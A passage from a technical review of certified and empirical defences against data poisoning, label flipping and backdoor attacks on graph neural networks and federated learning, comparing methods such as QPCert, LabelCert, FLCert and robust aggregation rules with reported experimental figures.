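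The last replacement makes the certificate conservative because it lets the attacker choose every kernel entry separately. Suppose $C=1$ and the kernel is the inner product of the features. Training nodes A and B have opposite labels, features of length 1 and no similarity to each other. Their similarities to the test node are 0.6 and 0.5, and both have weight 1, so the model predicts A's label by a margin of 0.1. The attacker can multiply B's features by any factor from 0.8 to 1.25. Multiplying by 1.25 raises B's similarity to the test node to 0.625, but it also raises B's similarity to itself to 1.56, so training reduces B's weight to 0.64 and its contribution falls to 0.4. Shrinking B's features also reduces its contribution, so the prediction is robust. The relaxed program, however, can combine the similarity of 0.625 with the old weight of 1. B's contribution then exceeds A's, and the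 program fails to certify the prediction.

Gosch and colleagues compared the certificates with attacks that follow the gradient through the whole training process. The certificates nearly matched the attack results for small feature changes, but the gap widened as the changes grew.

### Feature poisoning and backdoors

The same program covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker also controls the test node's features. This widens the bounds on the test node's similarity to the labelled nodes. In the backdoor experiments, the test node joins the graph only after training.

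Gosch and colleagues used Cora-ML with 20 labels per class and features that a language model computed from the papers' abstracts. They also tested two-class versions of Cora-ML and WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, with 10 labels per class, and synthetic graphs of 200 nodes. Across the experiments, the attacker could control from 1% to 100% of either the labelled or the unlabelled nodes.

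Even when the attacker could alter every labelled node, QPCert certified some predictions on both two-class datasets. A voting certificate cannot certify any predictions in this case, because it assumes a poisoned item can become anything. The graph networks also had much higher certified accuracy than a network that ignores edges.

That comparison favours the edge-free network more when the attacker controls only unlabelled nodes, because that network trains only on labelled nodes and the attack cannot affect its training. With 10% of the unlabelled nodes unverified on two-class Cora-ML, nearly all the graph networks still had higher certified accuracy than the edge-free network for changes up to $\delta=0.1$. Using the graph improved the guarantee here, whereas it was doubtful whether it did so for many of the certificates against edge changes.

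On the synthetic graphs, more edges raised the certified accuracy of a GCN against small feature changes and lowered it considerably against large ones, probably because averaging over more neighbours dilutes a small change at one of them, while a large change reaches more nodes. SGC, a simplified GCN without the ReLU, often did better than other architectures, but Gosch and colleagues suspect that the certificate may be tighter for it, which an exact certificate would settle.

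### An exact certificate for flipped labels

Sabanayagam and colleagues obtained one for attackers who flip training labels. Their method, LabelCert, uses the same SVM and the same optimality conditions, but the features and edges are clean, so every kernel entry is a known number. The unknown products now have the form $z_i=\tilde y_i\alpha_i$, where the poisoned label $\tilde y_i$ can only be 1 or −1. Four linear inequalities express such a product without any loss:

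$$-\alpha_i\le z_i\le\alpha_i,\qquad \alpha_i-z_i\le C(1-\tilde y_i),\qquad \alpha_i+z_i\le C(1+\tilde y_i).$$

The constraints force $z_i=\alpha_i$ when $\tilde y_i=1$ and $z_i=-\alpha_i$ when $\tilde y_i=-1$. The same technique handles the products of $\tilde y_i$ with $z_j$ in the optimality conditions. Since nothing is relaxed, a positive minimum proves that the prediction is robust, and a negative minimum comes with a set of flipped labels that changes the prediction. On the Karate Club network, a small graph of friendships in a sports club, flipping one label reduced a GCN's accuracy by 50%.

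The first results certify each node separately. Two-class Cora-ML had 20 training labels, so flipping 5% means flipping one. Against one flip, APPNP, the model based on personalised PageRank, had a certified accuracy of 79.1%. GraphSAGE, which combines a node's own description with the average of its neighbours', had 52.8%, and the edge-free network had 22.7%. The low figures reflect real weaknesses, because the certificate is exact.

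The collective version adds a 0-or-1 variable for each test node to record whether its prediction changed, and maximises the sum of these variables. The table shows the percentage of 50 test predictions on two-class Cora-ML that stay the same under the worst set of flips, averaged over five runs. This percentage includes predictions that were wrong before any flips.

| Model | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips | 6 flips | 10 flips |
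|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 8.4 |
| SGC | 88.8 | 63.2 | 49.6 | 46.0 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 8.4 |
| APPNP | 89.6 | 62.4 | 45.6 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 38.8 | 0.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 80.4 | 56.8 | 48.4 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 37.6 | 12.0 |
| Edge-free network | 66.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 37.6 | 34.4 | 17.2 |

### The plateau at intermediate budgets

The GCN's share falls by about 31 percentage points with the second flip, but by only five between three flips and six. Sabanayagam and colleagues found such a plateau on several datasets. It was clearest on Polblogs, a network of political blogs, where the GCN's share stayed at 42.0% as the proportion of flipped labels rose from 15% to 30%. The plateau was weaker on the two-class versions of CiteSeer and WikiCS, and making the synthetic graphs denser could produce it. They consider the cause unknown.

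Much of this may be because all the collective results are for two classes. If an attacker gets the model to assign the rarer label to every node, the predictions that already had that label, say 42%, stay the same. Changing those as well would mean swapping the two labels throughout the graph, which takes far more flips. This would fit the collapse once half the labels are flipped, and also the results on Polblogs, where different architectures ended up near the same level. SGC kept 89.6% of its predictions there with 10% of the labels flipped, but only 45.2% at 20% and 42.4% at 25%.

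If this explanation is right, the plateau offers little protection, because the attacker has already eliminated one of the two classes. The plateau should also be lower with more classes, since the rarest label then usually has a smaller share.

### Which architectures withstand flipped labels

Exact certificates allow a fair comparison between architectures because differences in tightness cannot distort the results. No architecture was the most robust on every dataset. When Sabanayagam and colleagues certified nodes separately, the most robust was APPNP on two-class Cora-ML, SGC on the synthetic graphs, and a GCN with skip connections, which feed the original features into later layers, on two-class CiteSeer.

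Some patterns held across datasets. In the collective results, SGC ranked above the ordinary GCN overall, so removing the ReLU did no harm. Extra layers usually reduced robustness, even with skip connections. Giving a model more information from the graph helped against small and intermediate attacks but hurt against strong ones. On two-class Cora-ML, two-class CiteSeer and the synthetic graphs, the edge-free network had the worst average rank when up to 10% of the labels were flipped and the best when half were flipped.

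The ranking is exact only for a given choice of training labels, and the results varied a lot between choices. With two flips on Cora-ML, SGC led the GCN by 7.6 percentage points, but each had a standard deviation of around ten points, so five runs are too few to establish small differences.

### From infinite width to an actual network

All these results are for the SVM, and therefore for an infinitely wide network. The output of a network whose narrowest layer has width $w$ differs from the SVM's by at most a constant times $\ln w/\sqrt w$, with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. The factor $\ln w/\sqrt w$ falls slowly, from 0.46 at a width of 100 to 0.09 at 10,000 and 0.014 at a million.

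The guarantee carries over to a real network only if the worst-case margin is larger than this difference. Nobody can check that at present because the constant is unknown. Sabanayagam and colleagues derived how the constant depends on the network's depth and on how far the parameters move during training, but they note that the literature lacks the numbers needed to compute it. For a GCN of ordinary width, the certificate is therefore evidence about how such models behave, not a proof about any prediction. This uncertainty shrinks only with a wider network, whereas the error rate in randomized smoothing shrinks with more samples.

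An operator who needs the proof can use the SVM itself as the classifier. It trains almost instantly on a few dozen labels, and its certificates are deterministic.

Existing direct certificates for finite-width networks are weak. One earlier method computes upper and lower bounds on every parameter after each training step. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, these bounds become useless within a few steps, especially with many classes. In their CIFAR-10 test, the method certified clearly fewer predictions than the kernel approach, even though they applied it to a single linear layer trained for only two passes over the data.

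### The limit on the number of labels

The programs also limit how much labelled data the model can use. QPCert has two 0-or-1 variables per labelled node and LabelCert has three, and solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables. LabelCert needs many more variables when there are several classes, for example 3,125 for CiteSeer's six classes and 120 labels. The largest training set in the QPCert experiments had 140 labels, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues put LabelCert's practical limit at a few hundred labels. ST-GPA, which votes among models trained on separate parts of a graph, can use many more.

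For two classes and 20 labels, LabelCert took from a few seconds to a few minutes to certify one node. The collective program took 4.2 hours on average on two-class Cora-ML and up to three days in rare cases. For several classes, an exact certificate for one node took between one and 30 minutes. Sabanayagam and colleagues used a relaxed version instead on the full Cora-ML dataset.

Trying every combination of label flips should be feasible for their smallest problems, although they call it infeasible for more than one or two flips. Twenty binary labels have only about a million combinations, and a computer can train an SVM on 20 nodes in roughly a millisecond. Trying them all should take less than an hour and would give the sample-wise and collective answers for all budgets at once. With 120 labels, there are 3.7 billion ways to choose just six to flip, so a mathematical program is the only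 option.

### Removing the inner problem for image data

Mohgaonkar and colleagues found a way to certify against flipped labels with tens of thousands of training examples. Their method, ScaLabelCert, makes $C$ so small that

$$\sum_{j}|Q_{ij}|\le\frac1C\quad\text{for every training example } i.$$

No example can then have a margin above 1, whatever the labels, so giving every example the maximum weight $C$ is always optimal. The inner problem therefore no longer needs to be solved, and the prediction is the sign of $\sum_i\tilde y_iQ_{ti}$, a vote of the training labels weighted by each example's similarity to the test input.

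Flipping a label reverses the sign of its example's contribution to the predicted label. To find the worst attack, it is enough to sort the contributions and flip labels in order, largest contribution first, until the total changes sign. Suppose five examples contribute 4, 3, 3, 2 and −2, for a total of 10. Flipping the largest lowers the total to 2, and then flipping one of the next largest lowers it to −4, so the exact radius is one flip. With several classes, the method repeats this for each rival class.

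The approach also works for kernel regression, which corresponds to a wide network trained with squared error. A constant $\lambda$ controls regularisation, or how much the model smooths over individual labels. Each example's influence depends on the features and $\lambda$ but not on the labels, so the same sorting procedure applies.

On CIFAR-10, a single SVM had some predictions certified against up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set, while the partition ensemble of Levine and Feizi had none certified beyond 500. Splitting the data often made the new certificates worse. On the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, a single regression model kept a certified accuracy near 80% at the number of flips where the best ensemble of such models reached zero. On all ten digits with strong regularisation, the median certified radius was 356 flips with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200. With weak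 regularisation, more partitions helped, because one flipped label could easily change a model's prediction.

The CIFAR-10 model is much simpler than a typical image network. It classifies features that another network learned from the images without using labels, and it is in effect a linear classifier because its hidden layer has no nonlinear function. The guarantee covers only flipped labels. An attacker who could alter the images might corrupt the features for every partition at once.

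A very small $C$ can also reduce accuracy, because it prevents the SVM from giving informative examples more weight than others. Mohgaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that a very small $C$ may not be best for clean accuracy but describe their CIFAR-10 results as competitive. On MNIST the condition is easy to meet, since it allows values of $C$ around 100.

The shortcut works with any kernel, so it could remove the limit on labels for graph networks too, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested it only on images. It might reduce accuracy only slightly. When Sabanayagam and colleagues tuned a GCN on the six-class CiteSeer data, they selected $C = 0.0001$. With 120 labels, this value meets the condition as long as the absolute values of the kernel entries in each row average no more than 83.

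## Federated graph learning

The graph certificates described so far assume that one party holds all the training data. In federated graph learning, each client keeps its own graphs, and the clients train a shared graph network by federated averaging. Banks, for example, could train a model to spot suspicious customers without sharing their records. Each customer's transactions form one graph, which the model labels as a whole. The same approach works for laboratories with collections of molecules.

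In this setting, a backdoor attack poisons training through malicious clients and then alters the graphs that the finished model classifies.

### Triggers fitted to each graph

In a graph backdoor attack, the attacker picks a few nodes of a graph and replaces the links among them with a small subgraph, the trigger. *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022) studied attacks in which each malicious client trains with its own random trigger, placed at a random position. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses*, instead fit the trigger to each graph. Every malicious client trains a small network that finds the most important nodes and chooses links and features for them.

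The experiments used 40 simulated clients, or 20 for the small MUTAG dataset. A fifth of the clients were malicious and put triggers into half of their training graphs. Backdoor accuracy is the share of triggered test graphs that receive the attacker's label.

| Dataset | Graphs | Accuracy without attack | Backdoor accuracy, random triggers | Backdoor accuracy, fitted triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
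| BITCOIN | Transactions | 73% | 63% | 99% |
| MUTAG | Molecules | 74% | 52% | 95% |
| PROTEINS | Proteins | 73% | 51% | 90% |
| DD | Proteins | 73% | 40% | 86% |
| COLLAB | Researchers' collaborations | 75% | 54% | 86% |
| RDT-M5K | Online discussions | 53% | 57% | 90% |

Yang and colleagues summarise these results as over 90% on almost all datasets, but only BITCOIN and MUTAG exceed 90% in this comparison. Accuracy on graphs without a trigger fell by at most two percentage points.

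Some of this success may not come from poisoning. With one malicious client that poisoned a tenth of its graphs, backdoor accuracy was between 67% and 78%. On BITCOIN, each client held about 11 of the 438 training graphs, so that client poisoned roughly one graph, yet backdoor accuracy was 74%. The model is unlikely to learn a reliable trigger from one graph. Rewiring the most important nodes probably causes many cleanly trained models to misclassify graphs too, as in an ordinary evasion attack. Testing the triggers on a cleanly trained model would show how much the poisoning adds.

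The empirical defences that Yang and colleagues tried did not stop the attack. In the default setting with four-node triggers, 200 more rounds of training on clean graphs lowered backdoor accuracy by at most four percentage points. The extra training helped more against five-node triggers with 30% of the clients malicious, lowering backdoor accuracy from above 90% to between 60% and 77%. Distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the old one, lowered backdoor accuracy by at most six points. Pruning a fifth of the model removed the backdoor on MUTAG but cut ordinary accuracy to 33%, the same as giving all 63 test molecules the rarer label.

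They did not test robust aggregation rules. *Hide and Find* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a partly different set of data. Under Krum, the fitted triggers failed completely on a fake-news dataset but not on the other five. With no defence and only a tenth of the malicious clients' graphs poisoned, the triggers' success rate ranged from 3% on DD to 94% on the fake-news dataset. The attack is therefore less reliable than the table suggests.

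### Dividing the test graph

*Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2020) had already tried a certified defence based on randomized smoothing and found it ineffective in some scenarios. That defence covered only changes to edges, and its guarantee could be wrong with a small probability. Yang and colleagues' defence is deterministic and also covers changes to node features. It uses the trained model unchanged, whether or not the model is poisoned, and divides each test graph into $T$ subgraphs by hashing, much as GNNCert does. Each edge is assigned to one subgraph, as are each node's features. The model labels every subgraph, and the most common label is the output.

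Every subgraph contains all the nodes, but no two subgraphs share an edge or a node's features. Changing one edge or one node's features therefore alters at most one vote, and the vote-margin bound for separate groups of clients gives the certified radius. The radius counts changed edges plus nodes with changed features. A trigger on five nodes can change up to ten edges and five sets of features, or 15 in total, and a trigger on six nodes can change up to 21. A radius of 20 therefore covers every trigger on five nodes but not every trigger on six.

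Yang and colleagues need only 30 subgraphs for a maximum radius of 15 against both kinds of change, while GNNCert needs 900. But each of their subgraphs is harder to classify. The hashes for edges and nodes are unrelated, so about 93% of edges land in a subgraph where neither endpoint has its features.

### Certified accuracy on nearly empty subgraphs

Certifying a trigger of size 20 takes at least 40 subgraphs, even if all the votes agree. Yang and colleagues report that certified accuracy at this size is close to normal accuracy in some cases and moderately lower in others. On BITCOIN, certified accuracy at size 13 was 44% with 30 subgraphs and 58% with 50, compared with a normal accuracy of 73%. The largest certified radius for any BITCOIN graph was 13 with 30 subgraphs and 23 with 50.

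The gap was also large on MUTAG and PROTEINS, because the model had been trained only on whole graphs and misclassified too many subgraphs. Yang and colleagues therefore trained it further on subgraphs of the benign clients' graphs. This raised certified accuracy considerably on BITCOIN, MUTAG and PROTEINS but lowered it on the other three datasets, whose graphs are larger or denser. The extra training also requires knowing which clients are benign. For *FedLSG*, an empirical defence against the same kind of attack, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the server cannot identify them. If malicious clients joined the extra training, they could make the model less accurate, although the certificate would still hold for the resulting model.

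The BITCOIN test graphs are split evenly between two labels, so always predicting the same label would be 50% accurate. The 44% is below this baseline, and the 58% is only slightly above it, measured on 100 graphs.

Small graphs also leave little in each subgraph. An average BITCOIN graph has about 15 nodes and 14 edges. When the defence divides it into 50 subgraphs, about 28 of them have no edges or features. These subgraphs are identical, so the model gives them all the same label, which can depend only on the number of nodes. The certificate does not cover attacks that add or remove nodes, so a classifier that only counted nodes would have an unlimited radius. Comparing the defence with such a classifier would show how much the edges and features contribute.

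Large graphs keep more edges in each subgraph, but attacks on them can also be larger. Liu and colleagues' own attack changes the features of about a tenth of the nodes. In an average DD graph that is 28 nodes, more than any vote among 50 subgraphs can certify against.

### A backdoor accuracy of zero

Yang and colleagues also applied the vote to test graphs on which their attack had succeeded. None of them still received the attacker's label at any number of subgraphs, share of malicious clients or trigger size tested. They call this a certified backdoor accuracy of 0. Dividing the graph scatters the trigger's edges and features, so too few subgraphs contain enough of it to activate the backdoor.

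"Certified" has a weaker meaning here than in certified accuracy. For a graph that already contains a trigger, the method counts the votes and checks whether the attacker's label wins. The result is certain for that graph but does not extend to any other trigger. The attack was also designed to fool the model on whole graphs. An attacker who knew about the division could look for triggers that still work when scattered, and the zero result does not show that none exist. Only the certificate for clean graphs limits such an attacker, and only up to its radius.

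These graphs also got their correct label back in 100% of cases on four datasets, 96% on COLLAB and 92% on RDT-M5K. Those four are the two-class datasets, where the only label other than the attacker's is the correct one. A vote that always returned this other label would also score 0% and 100%, so these figures are informative only together with the accuracy on clean graphs.

### Limits on the test graph and limits on the clients

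The certificate of Yang and colleagues limits what an attacker can achieve by changing a test graph. It holds even if every client is malicious, because it compares the same poisoned model's predictions for the graph with and without the trigger. If poisoning has already made the model mislabel the graph without the trigger, the certificate guarantees the wrong label.

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) gives the opposite guarantee by voting among groups of clients. An input containing a trigger gets the label that training without malicious clients would have given to that same input, trigger included. This removes the effect of the poisoning, but the label is still wrong if the rewired nodes also fool a cleanly trained model. The single-client results suggest that this could happen often with fitted triggers.

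No published certificate for federated graph models appears to cover both malicious clients and changes to the test graph. The closest is QPCert, a backdoor certificate by Gosch and colleagues, but it applies to a single graph stored in one place and covers only limited changes to features.

Combining the two votes should be possible. Suppose $G$ separate groups of clients each train a model, and every model labels all $T$ subgraphs of the test graph. One malicious client can corrupt the $T$ votes of its group's model, and one change to the graph can corrupt the $G$ votes on one subgraph. With $m$ malicious clients and $r$ changes, the number of corrupted votes is at most

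$$mT+rG-mr,$$

and the prediction holds if the winner leads by more than twice this number. With 20 groups and 30 subgraphs, four malicious clients and six changes can corrupt 216 of the 600 votes, so the winner needs at least 517.

Such a large majority would be hard to reach. With 20 groups, the experiments of Yang and colleagues would have two clients per group. Each model for DD would train on about 32 proteins and then have to classify subgraphs with a thirtieth of the edges. The method might work better with thousands of clients that hold large graphs.

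### Certified watermarks

A backdoor can also serve as evidence of who owns a model. The owners train the model to give a chosen label to graphs that contain a secret pattern, called a watermark. If they suspect that somebody has stolen it, they show a trusted judge that the suspected model gives this label to their watermarked graphs. The thief will try to remove the watermark without making the model less accurate.

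*FedGMark* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies that a watermark in a federated graph model survives certain changes to the model. Clients fit watermarks to their own graphs, much as backdoor attackers fit their triggers. The model consists of several complete graph networks, called submodels, which vote on the label. Each layer belongs to one submodel, so a thief who replaces a layer with arbitrary values can change only one vote. The usual vote-margin bound then gives the number of layers a thief can change without altering the chosen label, which is at most two with four submodels. With 16 submodels, 86% of the watermarked MUTAG graphs were certified to keep the chosen label when a thief changes any five layers. Training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of submodels.

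The limit matters in practice. Yang and colleagues simulated a thief who had labelled data and some of the watermarked graphs. The thief replaced the most damaging layers of a model made up of four submodels. On MUTAG, watermark accuracy was 89% after two layers were replaced, 54% after three and 16% after five. Ordinary accuracy changed by less than four percentage points, so the thief would still have had a useful model.

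Unlike the others, this guarantee covers an attacker who changes the finished model. It assumes that the watermarked graph stays fixed and that all clients and the server are honest during training. The prediction it preserves is one that the owners deliberately made wrong. The certificate therefore gives no protection against poisoned training or altered test graphs. It also does not show that the watermark identifies the owners, which would require that models trained independently by others do not give the watermarked graphs the chosen label.

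The certificate also does not cover ordinary ways of adapting a stolen model. Fine-tuning usually changes every layer slightly, and the certificate covers changes to only a limited number of layers, however small the changes are. In tests, fine-tuning and distillation usually lowered watermark accuracy by at most five percentage points, but in one case on MUTAG, distillation lowered it from 89% to 70%.

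A thief might be able to hide FedGMark's watermark without changing the stolen model, by running it behind a defence tested in the other study by Yang and colleagues. That defence divides each test graph and votes on the subgraphs. It removed every successful backdoor in that study, and FedGMark's watermarks are backdoors of a similar kind. The defence would also reduce the model's accuracy somewhat. Yang and colleagues do not test whether it hides the watermark.

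Later work moves away from triggers that look unlike the training data. Li and Shen (2025), in *Robust and Hard-to-Remove GNN Watermarking via Topological Invariant Perception*, train the model to predict how well connected a set of secret graphs are. They prove that, for a restricted class of watermark decoders, it is NP-complete to decide whether a watermark can be removed exactly. A fast method for all cases is therefore unlikely, but a thief may need only an approximate removal that works on one model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Watermark-based Fingerprint Framework for GNNs Ownership Verification*, address thieves who train a copy of a model on data without the watermark. They generate graphs that resemble the training data but on which different models give very different outputs, and use those differences as a fingerprint.

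## How the guarantees compare with empirical defences

Most defences for federated learning and graph neural networks have no certificate and are supported only by tests against known attacks. These empirical defences usually train a single model, so they need less computation than defences that use voting or added noise, and they often keep more accuracy. Whether a certificate is worth the extra computation and possible loss of accuracy depends on how well empirical defences resist attacks that their designers did not anticipate.

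### Aggregation rules that limit outliers

In federated learning, the best-known empirical defences change how the server combines the clients' updates. The median rule takes the median of the submitted values for each parameter. Trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Krum compares whole updates. It adds up each update's squared distances to the updates closest to it and adopts the update with the lowest total. FLTrust needs a small clean dataset on the server. The server computes its own update from this data and gives more weight to client updates that resemble its own.

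Suppose four honest clients want to change a parameter by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a malicious client sends 100. The average is 20.8, but the median is 1.1, and so is the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values. If the attacker sends −100 instead, both rules return 1.0. The honest clients alone would have produced 1.05, so the attacker can move the result by only 0.05 in either direction. However, it can shift every parameter at once, and in a model with a million parameters, shifts of 0.05 add up to a vector of length 50. The attacker can also repeat the attack in the next round.

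The proofs that Cao and colleagues discuss establish limits of this kind on the parameters. Other proofs show that training still converges, but a model can converge and still misclassify the inputs an attacker cares about. Turning a limit on movement into a certificate takes one more step. If the parameters move by at most $d$, and each unit of movement changes the winning label's lead over its rivals by at most $L$, the prediction is safe when

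$$\text{lead}>L\,d .$$

In a linear model, for example, if the difference between two labels' weight vectors moves by 0.5, the gap between their scores on an image vector of length 10 can change by up to 5. In a deep network, a small movement can have a much larger effect, and it is hard to find a useful bound on $L$.

### Federated defences that later attacks broke

Cao and colleagues (2022) cited several studies in which malicious clients substantially lowered the accuracy of models trained with robust aggregation rules. In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, Fang and Chen (2023) tested six empirical defences against a backdoor attack designed to avoid detection. Three of the defences repair the global model by pruning it or by training it to imitate the clients' models, and the other three change the aggregation. With four of 20 clients malicious, the attack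 got past all six defences on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a harder image dataset. Two older attacks failed against several of the defences on Tiny ImageNet, so testing only those older attacks would have made the defences look effective.

Bulyan, an aggregation rule that both selects whole updates and checks each parameter, resisted the backdoor longest. Its theory requires at least $4f+3$ clients to withstand $f$ malicious ones, so 20 clients should withstand up to four. After 100 rounds on Tiny ImageNet, however, the backdoor worked on 93% of the images containing the trigger when four clients were malicious, compared with 10% for two and 100% for eight.

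All six defences also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 when there was no attack. Plain averaging reached 71.7%, Bulyan 61.0%, and the other five defences between 63.3% and 70.0%. Empirical defences can therefore reduce accuracy, particularly when honest updates differ because clients hold different kinds of data, as they did here.

In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) broke eight defences using only fake clients, without knowing the defence or any honest client's data. Many of the resulting models did no better than random guessing. The effects of earlier attacks had partly cancelled out between rounds, which made the defences look stronger than they were. The researchers also designed new defences against their own attack and then adapted the attack to defeat them.

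The eight included FLTrust and FLCert. FLCert's certificate covers only a limited number of malicious clients, so the attack's success does not contradict it. Xie, Fang and Gong argue that an attacker can easily exceed that number by simulating phones.

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences for all kinds of machine learning and found that researchers still almost never tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. In more than 3,000 experiments of their own, they found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the dataset, the model and the attack.

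Results from 2026 give no reason to think that robust aggregation has become dependable. In tests by Liu and colleagues, for example, Krum's performance on federated graphs was mixed. Nakada and colleagues chose a certified method because attackers can adjust their updates so that the updates no longer stand out.

### Graph defences and attackers who know them

Empirical defences for graph networks often start from an observation about known attacks. For example, early attacks tended to link nodes with dissimilar features, so Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between such nodes before training, and GNNGuard reduces the influence of those edges in every layer. SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, because this removes most of the changes made by one well-known attack. Soft-Median-GDC aggregates neighbours' messages with a robust approximation of the median instead of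 a weighted mean. Adversarial training includes attacked graphs in the training data.

An attacker who knows about a filter can search only among edges that pass it. An attack designed for a particular defence in this way is called adaptive. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) sorted 49 published defences into categories and built adaptive attacks against seven popular ones, which they chose before running any experiments. They also tuned each defence for maximum robustness at the same clean accuracy. For comparison, they computed attacks on an ordinary GCN and applied them to the defended model, as most researchers had done to test their defences.

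For attacks on the whole test set, they measured robustness by the area

$$\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a\big)\,db,$$

where $c(b)$ is the accuracy under the strongest attack found with $b$ changed edges, $a$ is the accuracy of the graph-free baseline, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the two are equal. Beyond $b_0$, the defender would do better to ignore the edges. Suppose a defended model starts at 84%, the baseline has 74%, and an ordinary attack brings the model down to the baseline by changing 10% of the edges. If accuracy falls in a straight line and an adaptive attack needs only 6%, the area shrinks by 40%.

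Mujkanovic and colleagues also found an average reduction of 40% across defences and types of attack. Almost half of the defences did worse than a tuned, undefended GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features, and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in certain settings, but less than their designers had reported. The more accurate defences were generally also more robust, so there was no sign that robustness to edge changes requires lower accuracy.

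SVD-GCN did worst. Its accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% with only 2% of the edges changed, far below that of a classifier that ignores edges. The adaptive attack tended to use edges that survive the simplification, often ones leading to nodes with many links. SVD-GCN's designers had tested their own adaptive attack without seeing such a collapse, so one adaptive test is weak evidence if the attack is poor. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about three days to develop a first working attack on SVD-GCN and half an hour for Jaccard-GCN.

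They also applied each attack to the other defences. In 15 of 16 cases, the attack designed for a defence damaged it most. They published the altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. SVD-GCN would have passed part of this test if the test had left out the graphs designed against it. The study does not include adversarial training, graph transformers or models that take their features from a language model, so the 40% figure does not apply to them.

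### Certified methods under actual attacks

A certificate is a worst-case guarantee, so a certified method may do much better against existing attacks. Cao and colleagues compared FLCert with a single global model on MNIST, using 1,000 clients in 200 groups and the same aggregation rule for both. With few or no malicious clients, the single model was generally at least as accurate, and backdoors succeeded against it less often. As the number of malicious clients grew, FLCert overtook the single model on both measures. The exception was when the aggregation rule was FLTrust, with which both methods withstood the attacks. These tests predate the 2024 attack that broke FLTrust.

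Nakada and colleagues compared CARVY-FL with FLCert under a backdoor attack in which malicious clients scale up their updates to dominate their group. They report the area under the curve of the percentage of failed backdoors against the number of malicious clients. On MNIST, the area was 877 for CARVY-FL and 789 for FLCert, or about 11% larger. This is equivalent to every backdoor failing with up to 8.8 malicious clients instead of 7.9. On Fashion-MNIST, CARVY-FL's area was 14.9% larger.

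CARVY-FL's advantage depends heavily on the number of attackers. With eight malicious clients out of 100, it reduced backdoor success by about 50% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST. With 10 or 11, it sometimes did worse than FLCert. This is because the test placed each of CARVY-FL's attackers in a separate group, so ten of them controlled half of the 20 votes, while FLCert's hashing often puts two attackers in the same group. Both voting methods were a large improvement over an undefended single model, on which backdoor attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time with one to three malicious clients.

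CRFL, which clips the global model and adds noise to it, did less well. In Fang and Chen's tests, their backdoor still succeeded almost 100% of the time when the noise was low. Noise strong enough to stop it in most rounds cut the model's accuracy by nearly half compared with plain averaging. The models were neural networks, which CRFL's proof does not cover, so the defender lost this accuracy without getting a certificate.

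Private training, in which the server clips each update and adds noise to the sum, lost much less accuracy. Xie and colleagues, who derived certificates from differential privacy, compared private training with six robust aggregation rules on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 200 clients. The table shows accuracy in percent with ten malicious clients. In the first attack, these clients optimise their updates without knowing the aggregation rule. In the second, they train on wrong labels and multiply their updates by 100.

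| Method | No attack | Optimised updates | Wrong labels, scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 88.1 | 80.9 | 51.2 |
| Median | 87.8 | 80.9 | 87.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 88.1 | 80.9 | 87.4 |
| Krum | 86.0 | 80.6 | 85.9 |
| Multi-Krum (averages several updates) | 88.0 | 80.9 | 87.9 |
| Bulyan | 88.0 | 80.9 | 87.7 |
| RFA | 88.0 | 80.9 | 87.8 |
| Private training, $\epsilon=0.77$ | 88.1 | 85.3 | 86.8 |
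| Private training, $\epsilon=0.32$ | 85.2 | 82.4 | 85.6 |

All six rules prevented nearly all of the damage from the scaled updates. None of them did better than plain averaging against the optimised updates, where private training at $\epsilon=0.77$ was more than four percentage points ahead.

The comparison favours private training in one respect, because its predictions pool 100 separately trained models. Elsewhere in the same paper, single models trained at $\epsilon=0.53$ averaged 78.6% accuracy, while pooling them raised accuracy to 86.5%. Pooling 100 models trained with the median or Krum might also have helped, but Xie and colleagues did not try this.

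### The gap between a proof and an attack

The same experiments show a gap of 62 percentage points between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for one method, dataset and budget. With $\epsilon=0.32$ and three malicious clients, the certified accuracy was 21.9%, while the most damaging of four attacks lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 83.9%. The accuracy under the worst possible attack therefore lies between 21.9% and 83.9%.

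Part of the gap comes from the proof. For two classes, the formula for the certified number of users certifies a prediction against three users only if the models' average confidence in the winning label is at least 88%, and many correct predictions fall short of that. The formula must cover the worst training algorithm that fits $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the average confidences. If the whole training behaved like a single addition of Gaussian noise with the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, an exact calculation would require only about 70%. Real training is more complicated, since it chooses clients at random in every round, but the example shows how much a tighter analysis might gain.

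With ten malicious clients, the certified accuracy was zero at every privacy level. At $\epsilon=0.32$ no model could have done better, because the formula gives a limit of 7.6 malicious clients even if all the models are completely confident in the right label. That zero therefore does not measure how the models would respond to ten malicious clients.

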